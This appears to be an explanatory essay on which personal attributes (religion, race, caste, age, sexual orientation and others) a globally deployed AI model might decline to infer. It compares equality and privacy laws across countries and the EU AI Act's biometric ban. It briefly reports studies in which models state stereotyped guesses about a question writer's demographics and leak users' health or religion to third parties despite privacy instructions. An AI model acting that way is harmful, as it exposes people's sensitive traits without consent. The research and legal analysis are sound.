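# Which personal attributes a globally deployed AI model should decline to infer

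## What it means for a model to infer an attribute, and three policies for declining

Attribute inference means drawing a conclusion about a personal characteristic, such as religion, age or health, that the person has not stated. People often do this from accents, surnames and clothes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it from text, voice, images and records of behaviour. One model may answer users in most countries, and those countries disagree about which characteristics deserve protection. So the company that trains a model (the developer) has to decide which attributes the model should decline to infer (its off-limits attributes). The organisation that uses the model in a product or a decision (the deployer) may have to decide again.

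The clues can be slight. One example in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) is a short public post about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", a mall crowded before Maghrib, and paying 28 for karak (a spiced tea) and snacks. "Roundabout" and "Mall" suggest the Gulf region, and the district, the price and the tea narrow it to Qatar. The mention of Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer, is also a hint about religion, but a weak one, because someone living in Qatar may use the word just to tell the time.

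Suppose a user uploads a few weeks of a colleague's messages, full of hints like that one, and asks what the colleague's religion is. Whether the model should answer depends partly on where the people involved are.

In Britain, purpose also matters. Under *What is special category data?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, a business may keep surnames and photographs that hint at religion without any special justification. If the business intends to infer someone's religion, or to treat them differently because of a guess about it, it is handling special category data, however unsure the guess. It then needs a justification from a legal list, such as the person's explicit consent. The ICO repeated this test in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making that it updated in March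 2026.

India has no such restricted kind of data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, the 2023 act covers all personal data and gives none of it heightened protection, so a colleague's religion has the same standing as a colleague's phone number. (The act is only partly in force, according to CMS INDUSLAW's *FAQs on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act and Rules*.) Japan's law is closer to Britain's. Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide* lists creed among the information that a Japanese business generally must not obtain without the person's prior consent. The general rule leaves open whether a business "obtains" someone's creed when a model guesses it.

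*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* does not apply to data that an individual processes for a personal or domestic purpose, and European law has a similar exemption for households. A co-worker asking out of curiosity and a personnel department could therefore send the model the same request but be in different legal positions.

### Four senses of "infer"

A model can do at least four things with the colleague's religion: represent it internally, let it shape an answer without saying so, state it, or record it and pass it on. A rule against one of these may not prevent the others.

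A language model first represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and then computes a reply from them. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read attributes from those activations. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used probes and found that models retained the demographics a user had given, even where some models refrained from stating them when asked. A reply that omits an attribute is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack it.

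A model's activations can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) make this point against earlier work with probes in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They then identify an internal signal that does track how far a passing cue, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, shifts a list of recommended films. In the colleague's case, the same kind of silent shaping might mean that the user asks for help with a team dinner and gets a menu without pork and without explanation. The menu might be considerate, or it might rest on a wrong guess that nobody gets the chance to correct.

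Stating is the most visible of the four. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, told models to guess who had written questions that contained no demographic information. Given "What should I know before going on a cruise?", one model answered that the writer was female, white, well off, urban and highly educated, and gave a reason for each, such as that cruises imply spare income. *DAIQ* argues that the model should have abstained. Because the prompt asked for a guess, the example is good evidence that models will state attributes on request, but weaker evidence of what they do unprompted.

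An assistant can reveal an attribute without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants a memory containing signs of one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes or a religion, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. An assistant that asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies has more or less told the hotel about the diabetes. To measure this, the researchers had a second model read only the exchange and guess the attribute. They sampled five replies per case and counted the case if any of them gave the attribute away. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the five models tested named the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases. The second model still had it among its top three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted how often it made the same guess when the memory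 held no such signs.

Of these senses of inference, "declining" fits stating an attribute best, because the model can turn down a request and an outsider can check that it did. It also fits explicit recording, such as a note of someone's probable religion in a customer file, though much depends on how the deployer has built the product. A rule against representation looks close to unworkable. The knowledge that Maghrib is a prayer is most of what a model needs to guess a user's religion, and the model needs the same knowledge to answer an innocent question about prayer times. A rule against silent shaping makes more sense, but refusal can't enforce it, because the user who wanted a dinner menu never asked for an inference. The developer would have to change the model's training or intervene on its activations. Declining only partly fits the leaks that Huang and colleagues measured. To prevent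 them, the assistant has to detect what a stranger could work out from its message, and an assistant with no representation of the attribute would probably be worse at that.

### Who the guess is about, and what it comes from

The colleague took no part in the conversation. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of the ways language models expose personal data, describes attribute inference as a harm to bystanders, whose private information is revealed to a malicious user. That description fits the colleague's case well enough, but it leaves out guesses about the user, which Panda and colleagues and Neplenbroek and colleagues study. A model can make those guesses without anyone acting maliciously.

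The difference matters for consent because explicit consent lifts the British restriction only if it comes from the person the data describe. Users can therefore consent for themselves but not for a colleague. Users can also correct a wrong guess about themselves, if they find out about it, and may want the model to guess. For example, someone who asks for recipes to break a fast is probably happy for the model to draw the obvious conclusion. However, the model tends to guess silently about users, whereas a question about a colleague gives it a request it can refuse. The two cases can also mix, as in the hotel example, where a third party learns an attribute of the user.

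The source of the guess matters too. People choose what they write, at least to a degree, but their face and voice go wherever they do. Under the ICO's guidance, a photograph becomes biometric data only when somebody applies "specific technical processing" to it, usually to build a template for automatic matching. Identifying the person in a picture is therefore separate from guessing their ethnicity, and the regulator's test of intention can cover the guess even if nobody has built a template. A model that declines to draw conclusions from faces can still draw them from the background. Mireshghallah and Li describe a craze from April 2025 in which users gave ChatGPT photographs of dimly lit bars and random street corners, and the model quickly and often correctly named the place.

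### Protected grounds, discrimination and sensitive data

A protected ground is a characteristic on which equality law forbids unjustified unequal treatment. The European Convention on Human Rights lists sex, race, colour, language, religion, political opinion and several others, and ends with "or other status" (quoted in Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe). National statutes differ in which grounds they list and whether courts may add more.

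Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable situation because of a protected ground, as when a manager passes over a colleague for being Sikh. Indirect discrimination, which need not be intentional, comes from a rule that looks neutral. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, such a rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that trains a system to favour employees who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, the system will give them lower scores, even though it has no information about their origin. Lateness is then a proxy, meaning permitted information that correlates with an off-limits attribute and can stand in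 for it. So a model could decline every question about ethnicity and still contribute to indirect discrimination.

Sensitive data are kinds of personal data that privacy law restricts more than the rest; EU law calls them special categories. The best-known list is in the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, of which Britain keeps its own version. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It lists exceptions, the first of which is explicit consent. Data can also count as sensitive if they reveal one of these attributes indirectly. *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a judgment of the CJEU,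 the EU's highest court, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including details about a named spouse or partner. The court held that publishing these details was processing of sensitive data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from them.

Roughly, equality law governs how people are treated, while privacy law governs what others may know or process about them. If the model answers "probably Sikh" and the user does nothing with the answer, there is no unequal treatment for equality law to address, but the inference may already breach privacy law. If the colleague had instead mentioned being Sikh over lunch and the manager had blocked a promotion because of it, that would be discrimination without any inference. The two areas of law overlap in purpose, since preventing discrimination is one of the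 ICO's reasons for restricting sensitive data. Their lists also overlap. Race, religion and sexual orientation are on both in Britain, and disability or pregnancy can count as health data. But age, a protected ground in British law, is missing from Article 9, and the ICO says expressly that financial data do not qualify. A developer who turns a list of protected grounds into a list of forbidden guesses therefore needs a separate argument for doing so. A law against treating Sikhs worse does not imply that nobody may know who is Sikh, and some laws require an organisation to know.

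### Three ways to draw up the list

Under a universal policy, the developer chooses one list of off-limits attributes on principle and uses it everywhere. A strictest-common policy puts an attribute off limits everywhere if any country served restricts it. A locally adaptive policy changes the list to match local law.

In an invented example, country A restricts guesses about race and religion, country B about race and caste (inherited social rank), and country C about race and age. The three lists overlap only on race. The strictest-common list is their union, which contains race, religion, caste and age. The locally adaptive policy applies each country's own list in that country.

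The universal list may differ from both the overlap and the union. A developer whose principle is to protect people from violence and prosecution might choose {race, religion, sexual orientation}, which includes an attribute that none of the three countries restricts and leaves out caste and age. The table compares each policy with each country's law.

| Country and its list | Strictest-common policy | Locally adaptive policy | Universal policy (race, religion, sexual orientation) |
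|---|---|---|---|
| A: race, religion | also blocks caste, age | matches | also blocks sexual orientation |
| B: race, caste | also blocks religion, age | matches | also blocks religion, sexual orientation; allows caste |
| C: race, age | also blocks religion, caste | matches | also blocks religion, sexual orientation; allows age |

Over-refusal means declining a request that was lawful and harmless. The strictest-common policy risks it on two attributes in every country, but never allows a guess that local law restricts. If the developer starts serving country D, which restricts only {political opinion}, the union grows to five attributes and the overlap becomes empty. A new country can never shorten the union or lengthen the overlap. The universal list changes only if the developer reconsiders the principle behind it, but that stability comes with the two gaps in the last column, where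 the model makes guesses that B and C forbid.

The locally adaptive column looks perfect mainly because the example doesn't specify "the place concerned". If the user is in B, the colleague in A and the deployer in C, only A restricts guessing the colleague's religion. Whether the model should decline then depends on whose location counts, and the model may not know any of the three.

Real lists are also less clear-cut than sets. Article 9 allows processing with explicit consent, so an attribute can be off limits for one user but not for another in the same country. Categories differ between countries. Japan's list includes "social status", which might or might not cover what country B calls caste. The size of the lists' union depends on which laws are included, since equality statutes add age and Article 9 adds trade union membership.

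## Which attributes equality laws protect, compared across countries

Legislators wrote the lists of protected grounds in equality law to govern how employers, landlords and officials treat people, so a ground on those lists may not belong on a list of attributes a model declines to infer. A developer who wants a ready-made list will probably still look there first, because the lists are public and legislators have debated most of the entries.

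One of the earliest international lists is in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. It covers race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, national or social origin, property, birth and "other status", according to Utrecht University's *Article 2*. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, repeats these grounds, according to the Equal Rights Trust's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights 1966*. The covenant's Article 4, which Religlaw reproduces, lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency, but not in a way that discriminates solely on race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. This shorter list omits political opinion, property and birth, so even in 1966 governments regarded some grounds as more negotiable than others.

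### Twelve lists side by side

The table below compares twelve lists, counting the Declaration and the covenant as one. The European treaty and directive rows follow *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022). The British row comes from the *Equality Act 2010* and the Canadian row from the *Canadian Human Rights Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985). The French row comes from *Article 225-1* (Foucher, 2023), which reprints the main list in the Penal Code. The New Zealand row follows a summary by the Asia Pacific Forum. The United States has no single equality act, so its row combines the federal employment statutes on civil rights, age, disability and genetic information. The Indian row uses Articles 15 and 16 of the country's constitution, the South African row uses section 9 of its constitution, and the Chinese row uses the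 Employment Promotion Law of 2007.

Courts can extend a semi-closed list to grounds that resemble the listed ones, but they cannot extend a closed list. All twelve lists include race (or ethnicity), sex and religion, so the middle column omits them.

| Text | Grounds besides race, sex and religion | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration and civil and political rights covenant | language, opinion, national origin, social origin, property, birth | semi-closed |
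| European Convention, Article 14 | the same, plus association with a national minority | semi-closed |
| EU Charter, Article 21 | language, opinion, social origin, national minority, nationality, property, birth, genetic features, disability, age, sexual orientation | semi-closed |
| Four EU equality directives | disability, age, sexual orientation | closed |
| United Kingdom | age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, sexual orientation, nationality (as part of race) | closed |
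| France | nation, age, disability, health, loss of autonomy, genetic characteristics, pregnancy, family situation, sexual orientation, gender identity, way of life, appearance, surname, residence, economic vulnerability, language, political opinion, union activity, whistleblowing | closed |
| United States (federal, employment) | national origin, age from 40, disability, genetic information, pregnancy (as part of sex) | closed |
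| Canada (federal statute) | national origin, age, disability, genetic characteristics, sexual orientation, gender identity or expression, marital and family status, pregnancy (as part of sex), pardoned convictions | closed |
| South Africa | social origin, birth, language, culture, age, disability, sexual orientation, marital status, pregnancy | semi-closed |
| India | caste, descent, place of birth, residence | closed |
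| New Zealand | national origin and nationality, age, disability, political opinion, employment status, marital and family status, sexual orientation, pregnancy (as part of sex) | closed |
| China (employment) | disability, carrying an infectious disease, being a rural worker | semi-closed |

The overlap is three attributes: race, sex and religion. The union is 28, after merging near-synonyms such as race, colour and ethnicity, or religion, belief and conscience. Besides the shared three, it contains:

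- national origin or nationality, age, disability, health, genetic characteristics, sexual orientation, gender identity, pregnancy, and marital or family status;
- political opinion, language, culture, social origin or birth, caste or descent, property or poverty, place of birth or residence, rural status, employment status, and pardoned convictions;
- six grounds that only the French list has, namely appearance, surname, way of life, loss of autonomy, union activity and whistleblowing.

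Disability is on nine of the twelve lists, age on eight and sexual orientation on seven. Eleven of the 28 attributes are on only one list. Without France's list, the total would fall to 22.

Both figures depend on the choice of texts, but the union depends on it much more than the overlap does. *Pour une réforme des motifs de discrimination et peut-être un peu plus* (2019) counts 24 grounds in the French Labour Code, 23 in the Penal Code and 15 in the civil-service statute. The Labour Code also protects the location of a person's bank account, so using it here would have lengthened the union further. The Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, puts the total for French law at more than 25. By contrast, India passed its first separate disability statute in 1995, but adding disability to India's row would not change the overlap, because the Declaration doesn't list disability.

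In December 2020, ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 81 of the UN's 193 member states with employment protection for sexual orientation and 11 with constitutional protection. A developer who blocked inferences only about attributes that every country protects would therefore not block inferences about sexual orientation, even though dozens of countries still criminalise gay sex and a correct guess there can be dangerous.

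### What the shared words cover

Even the three attributes that overlap do so partly in name only, because countries define race differently. In Britain, "race" includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so a landlord who turns away Poles commits race discrimination. The EU's directive on racial equality expressly excludes different treatment based on nationality, which the EU Charter covers in a separate clause, as Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*. In American employment law, "national origin" is a separate ground, and the Supreme Court decided in 1973 that it doesn't cover citizenship. India's constitution lists race and caste separately. In China the main category is *minzu*, usually translated as ethnicity or nationality, and the state recognises 56 such groups.

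French legislators were uneasy about the word "race", so the Penal Code refers to a "*prétendue race*" (so-called race) when it forbids distinctions based on someone's real or supposed membership of one. In a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius also uses "race" because lawyers do, but rejects theories that separate human races exist. A model that labels someone's race may therefore be applying a category that the local statute does not endorse.

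In Britain, the colleague who might be Sikh would be covered by protections for both religion and race. In *Mandla v Dowell-Lee* (1983), a case about a school that refused to admit a boy unless he gave up his turban, the House of Lords held that Sikhs are an ethnic group as well as a religious one, which brings them under British law on race. A developer who prohibited guesses about race but allowed guesses about religion would have to decide which rule applies to "probably Sikh".

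The legal meaning of "sex" varies between countries. In *Bostock v Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. New Zealand's Legislation Advisory Committee, in *Discrimination and distinguishing between different groups*, also places gender identity under sex. Britain's Supreme Court held in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, and transgender people there rely on the separate ground of gender reassignment. The three countries protect roughly the same people, so the difference matters little to an employer who has to avoid discriminating. It matters more to a model whose instructions mention only "sex", because the model could interpret the word as including or excluding gender identity.

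The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only people aged 40 or over, while Britain's Equality Act covers every age group. A model that infers a job applicant is 24 has therefore inferred a protected attribute in London, but not under federal law in New York.

### Grounds that belong to a place

Some protected attributes, most clearly caste, are hard to understand outside the society that produced them. Caste is an inherited rank, and in South Asia a surname, a village or a family occupation can be enough to suggest it. India has protected people from caste discrimination since its constitution came into force in 1950. Under section 9(5) of Britain's Equality Act, a minister "must by order" make caste an aspect of race, but no minister has done so. In *Tirkey v Chandhok* (2014), a case concerning a domestic worker from India, an appeal tribunal held that "ethnic origins" could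 already cover some caste discrimination. The British government decided in 2018 to leave the matter to the courts. Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination in 2023. The same year, California's governor vetoed a statewide bill, arguing that existing grounds such as ancestry already cover caste.

So an American or British developer could honestly believe that a rule on race covers caste, but the model might not apply it that way. A user can ask what community a job applicant with a given surname comes from without using the word "race", and a model that has enough information about the surname can answer without mentioning any attribute on a typical Western list.

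China's household registration system, the *hukou*, ties each person to a place and affects their access to schools and public services. For decades it also classed people as agricultural or non-agricultural. The Employment Promotion Law names rural workers but not registration in general, though its list of ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief ends with a character meaning "and so on". In 2019 the Hangzhou Internet Court relied on that ending to rule for a woman whom a resort company had rejected for a job, giving as its reason that she was from Henan, a province whose people face unflattering stereotypes. The court distinguished acquired factors related to the work, such as skills and qualifications, from ascribed ones, such as region, registration, age and appearance. It awarded her 10,000 yuan, and the Supreme People's Court later published the case as guidance for other judges.

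France protects place of residence for a related reason. An amendment published by the Assemblée nationale traces the idea to a 2008 opinion on jobs for young people from working-class districts, whose addresses deterred employers. The protection took effect on 23 February 2014, according to LégiSocial's *Lieu de résidence un nouveau motif de discrimination*. In 2016 the legislature added vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, according to AP-HP's *Loi n° 2016-832 du 24 juin 2016*. The ombudsman's guide, *Critères de discriminations et exemples de situations de discriminations*, lists residence, surname, appearance and economic vulnerability among the grounds that come from French law alone. In one of its examples, a shop refused a person's cheque because they lived in the neighbouring *département*.

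Legal protection for poverty and social standing can also vary within a single country. *Who Human Rights Laws Protect from Employment Discrimination*, HR Insider's guide to Canadian employment law, lists social condition and source of income as protected grounds for workers in some parts of Canada, but neither is on the federal list. In Quebec, social condition covers people on low incomes or welfare. A model therefore can't apply the right list based only on the fact that its user is in Canada.

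These grounds do not correspond closely to one another. Residence in France, household registration in China and caste in India all involve where somebody comes from, and all can be guessed from an address or a name. But a French postcode matters because it can link a person to a housing estate with a bad reputation. In Finland, a rule against inferring residence might needlessly stop a model from saying which city a restaurant reviewer lives in.

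### Lists that courts can and cannot extend

Whether judges can add attributes to an equality law depends on how its list is worded. The EU directive on employment covers only religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, so judges cannot add body weight. The French list is also exhaustive, as *Tous discriminés ?* points out, so it grows by statute. In 1972, French criminal law had five grounds, all concerning origin, ethnicity, nation, race or religion. New Zealand's list has also grown through legislation, and did not include sexual orientation until 1993, according to Community Law's *The illegal grounds of discrimination*.

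Open provisions, at the other extreme, name no grounds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of Article 20 of the EU Charter, under which "everyone is equal before the law". In principle, someone could use it to challenge a distinction based on the type of car they drive. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights falls between these extremes. Its phrases "such as" and "other status" leave room for additions, but the European Court of Human Rights reads them in line with the listed examples, so not every difference between people qualifies.

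Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius ask which kind of list works best for algorithmic decisions, because algorithms can sort people into classes that no legislature thought of. Dutch insurers, for instance, charged some drivers more for car insurance if their flat number included a letter, as in 4A. Under a closed list, a customer who objects has to prove that the pricing disadvantages a protected group, which can be hard. A company can also use a combination of facts to hide discrimination. In an invented example, 90% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin, so the company can penalise that group without recording anyone's skin colour.

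Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius acknowledge that closed lists have advantages. Companies know in advance what the law forbids, elected legislators choose the grounds, and naming a ground has symbolic force. Open provisions lack most of these advantages and can bring many trivial disputes to court. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a semi-closed list combined with an open possibility of justification. The customer could then challenge the flat-number rule directly, the insurer would have to defend it, and the judge would use the listed grounds to decide how strict to be. Over time, judges might come to treat low income as suspect. However, of the two European provisions of this type, Article 14 applies only together with another Convention right, and Article 21 of the Charter applies only where EU law is involved.

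This argument applies only partly to refusals by a language model. A court that extends a list hears both sides, gives reasons and guides later courts. A model instructed to avoid guessing "race, religion and similar attributes" extends the list alone, and may extend it differently for the next user. The user also cannot justify the request unless the developer builds in a step for it. Certainty therefore probably deserves more weight in a refusal list than Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give it in a statute. Their point about proxies still applies. Semi-closed lists also mean that a strictest-common policy can never be complete, because courts can add to the lists it combines.

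### How a court adds a ground

Canada has both a closed list, in the federal Human Rights Act, and a semi-closed one, in section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds governments. Section 15 guarantees equality without discrimination and "in particular" without discrimination on several named grounds. The Supreme Court of Canada read those words as also covering grounds analogous to the named ones. In *Andrews v Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), a British lawyer living permanently in Canada challenged a rule that only citizens could practise law in the province. The court recognised citizenship as an analogous ground, partly because non-citizens lack political power. In 1995 it added sexual orientation and marital status.

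The court settled the test in *Corbiere v Canada* (1999). Members of the Batchewana Indian Band who lived away from the reserve could not vote in the band's elections. The court asked whether the distinction rested on a characteristic that a person cannot change, or can change only at unacceptable cost to their identity. Most people's place of residence would not meet that test. For band members, the court reasoned, the decision to live on or off the reserve concerns their identity as Indigenous people, and many never had a free choice. It therefore recognised a new ground, "Aboriginality-residence". The judges also treated a recognised ground as available in every later case.

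Courts can use a semi-closed list to add grounds to a closed one. Alberta's human rights statute did not mention sexual orientation when a college in Edmonton dismissed Delwin Vriend, a laboratory coordinator, for being gay. In *Vriend v Alberta* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the omission breached section 15 and read the missing ground into the statute. A developer who had accurately copied Alberta's list the year before would soon have had an outdated list. Parliament has also changed the federal list through legislation. Department of Justice Canada's *Canadian Human Rights Act* (2017), an earlier version of the act, includes genetic characteristics but not gender identity or expression, which the current version includes.

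South Africa's constitution forbids unfair discrimination on grounds "including" those it lists. In *Harksen v Lane* (1997), the Constitutional Court held that an unlisted ground also counts if it is based on characteristics that could impair people's dignity or affect them in a comparably serious way. Discrimination on a listed ground is presumed unfair unless the party accused of it shows otherwise, but someone relying on an unlisted ground must prove the unfairness.

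In 2000, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that South African Airways had unfairly refused to employ Jacques Hoffmann as a cabin attendant because he had HIV. The court cited the intense prejudice that people with HIV faced and ordered the airline to give him the job. It did not need to decide whether HIV was a disability. In 2018, an equality court in the Western Cape went further and accepted poverty as a ground of discrimination, in a case about how few police officers the province's poor, mostly Black townships received.

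Canadian courts have mostly refused to treat poverty as an analogous ground. A person can stop being poor without becoming someone else, so poverty fits badly into a test of identity and immutability, which helps explain the courts' refusal. Poverty fits more easily into a test of dignity and serious harm.

### Immutability, stigma and vulnerability

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give four reasons for treating a ground as suspect: people may be unable to change the characteristic, decisions based on it may rest on prejudice or crude stereotypes, the group may be vulnerable, or the group may have a history of exclusion. Race meets all four almost everywhere, which is no doubt why it is on every list. For other attributes, some of these reasons apply and others don't.

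Immutability is an intuitive criterion for protecting an attribute, but it has many counterexamples. Conservatoires openly select for musical talent, which nobody chooses. Every list in the table protects religion, although a person can in theory abandon it. The European Court of Human Rights nonetheless reasoned in *Bah v United Kingdom* (2011) that because immigration status involves an element of choice, a government could justify unequal treatment based on it more easily than unequal treatment based on nationality.

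Lawyers often justify protecting religion by separating the holding of a belief from its expression. The law protects belief almost absolutely, because nobody should have to change their conscience to get a job. It protects outward practice less, so courts weigh an employee's wish to wear a headscarf against an employer's wish for a neutral workplace. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that this produces a spectrum with no clear border. The distinction is awkward to apply to attribute inference, because a model observes the expression and infers the belief. A rule that protects belief more strongly than expression would allow the model to describe a headscarf but not to draw the obvious conclusion about the wearer's religion.

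Many scholars prefer stigma and vulnerability as criteria because they explain how unequal treatment affects people. These criteria are harder to apply, because legislators disagree about whether obese people, asylum seekers, people with little education or people with unhealthy habits face the relevant kind of stereotyping. Few other countries would consider protecting smokers, but France prohibits discrimination based on "way of life", and its ombudsman gives the example of someone refused a job for smoking.

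Age meets some criteria for protection but not others. People cannot change their age, so it passes the immutability test, but the old are not a separate and permanent minority, because nearly everyone has been young and hopes to be old. The EU directive on employment reflects this by allowing even direct age distinctions if they are reasonably justified, including minimum ages for jobs and fixed ages for pensions, while there is no such general exception for race.

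Stigma is also a better guide than immutability to which guesses people would mind. Skin colour is immutable, but it is usually visible to others anyway. A pardoned conviction is easy to conceal, and a pardon is largely meant to stop other people from acting on the conviction. However, stigma varies by place, so a list of off-limits attributes based on it would vary too. For example, a guess that someone is Catholic is trivial in most of Italy but has at times been dangerous in Belfast.

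### From unequal treatment to inference

Equality law forbids a manager to hold back a colleague for being Sikh. It takes a further premise to conclude that a model must not guess that the colleague is Sikh. This could be the causal premise that such guesses lead to unequal treatment and that refusing to make them would prevent some of it, or the moral premise that an unwanted guess wrongs a person even if nobody acts on it.

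There is decent support for the premise that inferring an attribute can lead to discrimination. Direct discrimination usually requires a belief about the victim, but the belief need not be true. The French provision covers membership of a group, "*vraie ou supposée*" (true or supposed), though it covers economic vulnerability only when this is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. The Asia Pacific Forum explains that New Zealand's grounds apply even when someone only assumes that a person has the attribute, and that they extend to relatives and associates. A model's confident wrong guess can therefore lead to unlawful treatment as easily as a right one.

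In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that an employee had designed to imitate the decisions of earlier human selectors. The program deducted points from women and from applicants it classed as "non-Caucasian" based on their surnames and places of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally. The program could not have applied the racial deduction without inferring race, but banning that inference would not have made admissions fair, because the human selectors had already been discriminating, as Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts. A modern system trained on the same decisions might find its own proxies for race without ever classifying applicants by race.

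The causal premise also holds only where somebody is about to make a decision about the person. A genealogist may ask whether a great-grandfather's surname was Jewish, and a novelist may ask what a reader would conclude about a character's class from a page of dialogue. Neither is in a position to treat the person worse, but under a rule for the attribute as a whole, the model would refuse both requests along with the manager's.

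The lists also come with exceptions. Under EU law, an employer may distinguish by age for a good reason, and in rare cases by ethnicity, where it is a genuine requirement of the job. An employer who distinguishes on a listed ground may therefore still win a discrimination case. If a developer makes a model always refuse to infer a listed attribute, the model will be stricter than the law.

Equality law gives less support to the moral premise that guessing a protected attribute is wrong in itself. Many of the lists include sex and age, which people notice constantly and mostly without offence. The lists also omit information that many people guard closely, such as debts, an affair or a phone number. These would be obvious gaps in a law about what others may know, but they make sense in equality laws because those laws govern how people are treated.

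Legislators who wanted to limit what others could find out about a person's attributes usually wrote a separate rule. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made genetic characteristics a protected ground and, as the law firm Lavery explains, separately barred employers under federal labour law from collecting or using an employee's genetic test results without written consent. The federal Human Rights Act also treats it as discrimination to penalise someone for refusing to take a genetic test or disclose the results. These additions would have been unnecessary if the protected ground already implied a right to keep genetic characteristics private.

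Some equality laws restrict questions as well as decisions. Employment New Zealand, a government service, warns employers that the Human Rights Act prohibits questions about job applicants that suggest an intention to discriminate. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities before making a job offer. A recruiter who gives a model an applicant's CV and asks it the banned question seems to be evading the purpose of such a rule, whether or not its wording covers the request.

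These provisions apply to a particular relationship, and often to only one stage of it. They give a developer good reason to make a model decline when a recruiter asks it to guess an applicant's disability from a CV, but hardly any reason to make it decline when the applicant asks what the CV reveals.

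## Laws that restrict inference itself

Some laws restrict the guess itself, whatever anyone does with it afterwards. The most direct is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(g) bans AI systems that use people's biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer any of six characteristics:

- race
- political opinions
- trade union membership
- religious or philosophical beliefs
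- sex life
- sexual orientation

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All six characteristics also appear in Article 9 of the GDPR. That article covers health and genetic data too, which the ban omits, and it refers to "racial or ethnic origin" where the ban refers only to race. The ban also omits age, sex and disability, which most equality laws protect.

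### Faces and voices, but not text

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (European Commission, 2025) lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators will probably start from them.

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning one whose purpose is to assign people to categories.
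3. It categorises people individually, not just as a crowd.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to deduce or infer one of the six characteristics.

One of the Commission's examples is a system that claims to detect race from a voice. The ban applies if a vendor sells such software to call centres, because the software sorts callers one at a time, a voice is biometric data, and race is one of the six listed attributes. Software that sorts people by eye colour fails the fifth condition because eye colour is not on the list.

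The guidelines treat skin colour the same way as eye colour, which is harder to accept because a system could label faces as dark or light, and anyone reading the labels could then make the inference themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* raises a similar doubt about systems that avoid an explicit inference but still lead to the same outcome.

Tattoos and faces count as biometric data, but clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", do not. It is therefore illegal for a system to infer Christianity from a cross tattooed on someone's arm, but not from a cross on a chain. If the user from the earlier example uploaded a photograph of the colleague who might be Sikh, the ban would cover a guess based on the face but not one based on the turban. A model that processes the whole picture may use both, and it would be hard to tell which one produced the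 answer.

The ban does not cover guesses from ordinary text. According to the guidelines' discussion of emotions, software that detects feelings from what someone wrote does not use biometric data, but software that detects them from the rhythm of someone's typing does. Both bans use the same definition of biometric data, so the same distinction applies to religion or race. The ban therefore does not cover a model that reads a few weeks of a colleague's messages and answers "probably Sikh". If the messages were voice notes, whether the ban applies could depend on whether the model listened to the recordings or read a transcript.

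It is also unclear whether a general chatbot is a "biometric categorisation system" under the EU AI Act, since the definition depends on the system's purpose and a chatbot has no single purpose. The European Commission nevertheless applies the Act's bans to general-purpose systems and expects providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The definition applies more clearly when a company uses a chatbot to sort job applicants' photographs by apparent religion, because the company has supplied the purpose. A private individual who does the same out of curiosity is not a deployer under the Act.

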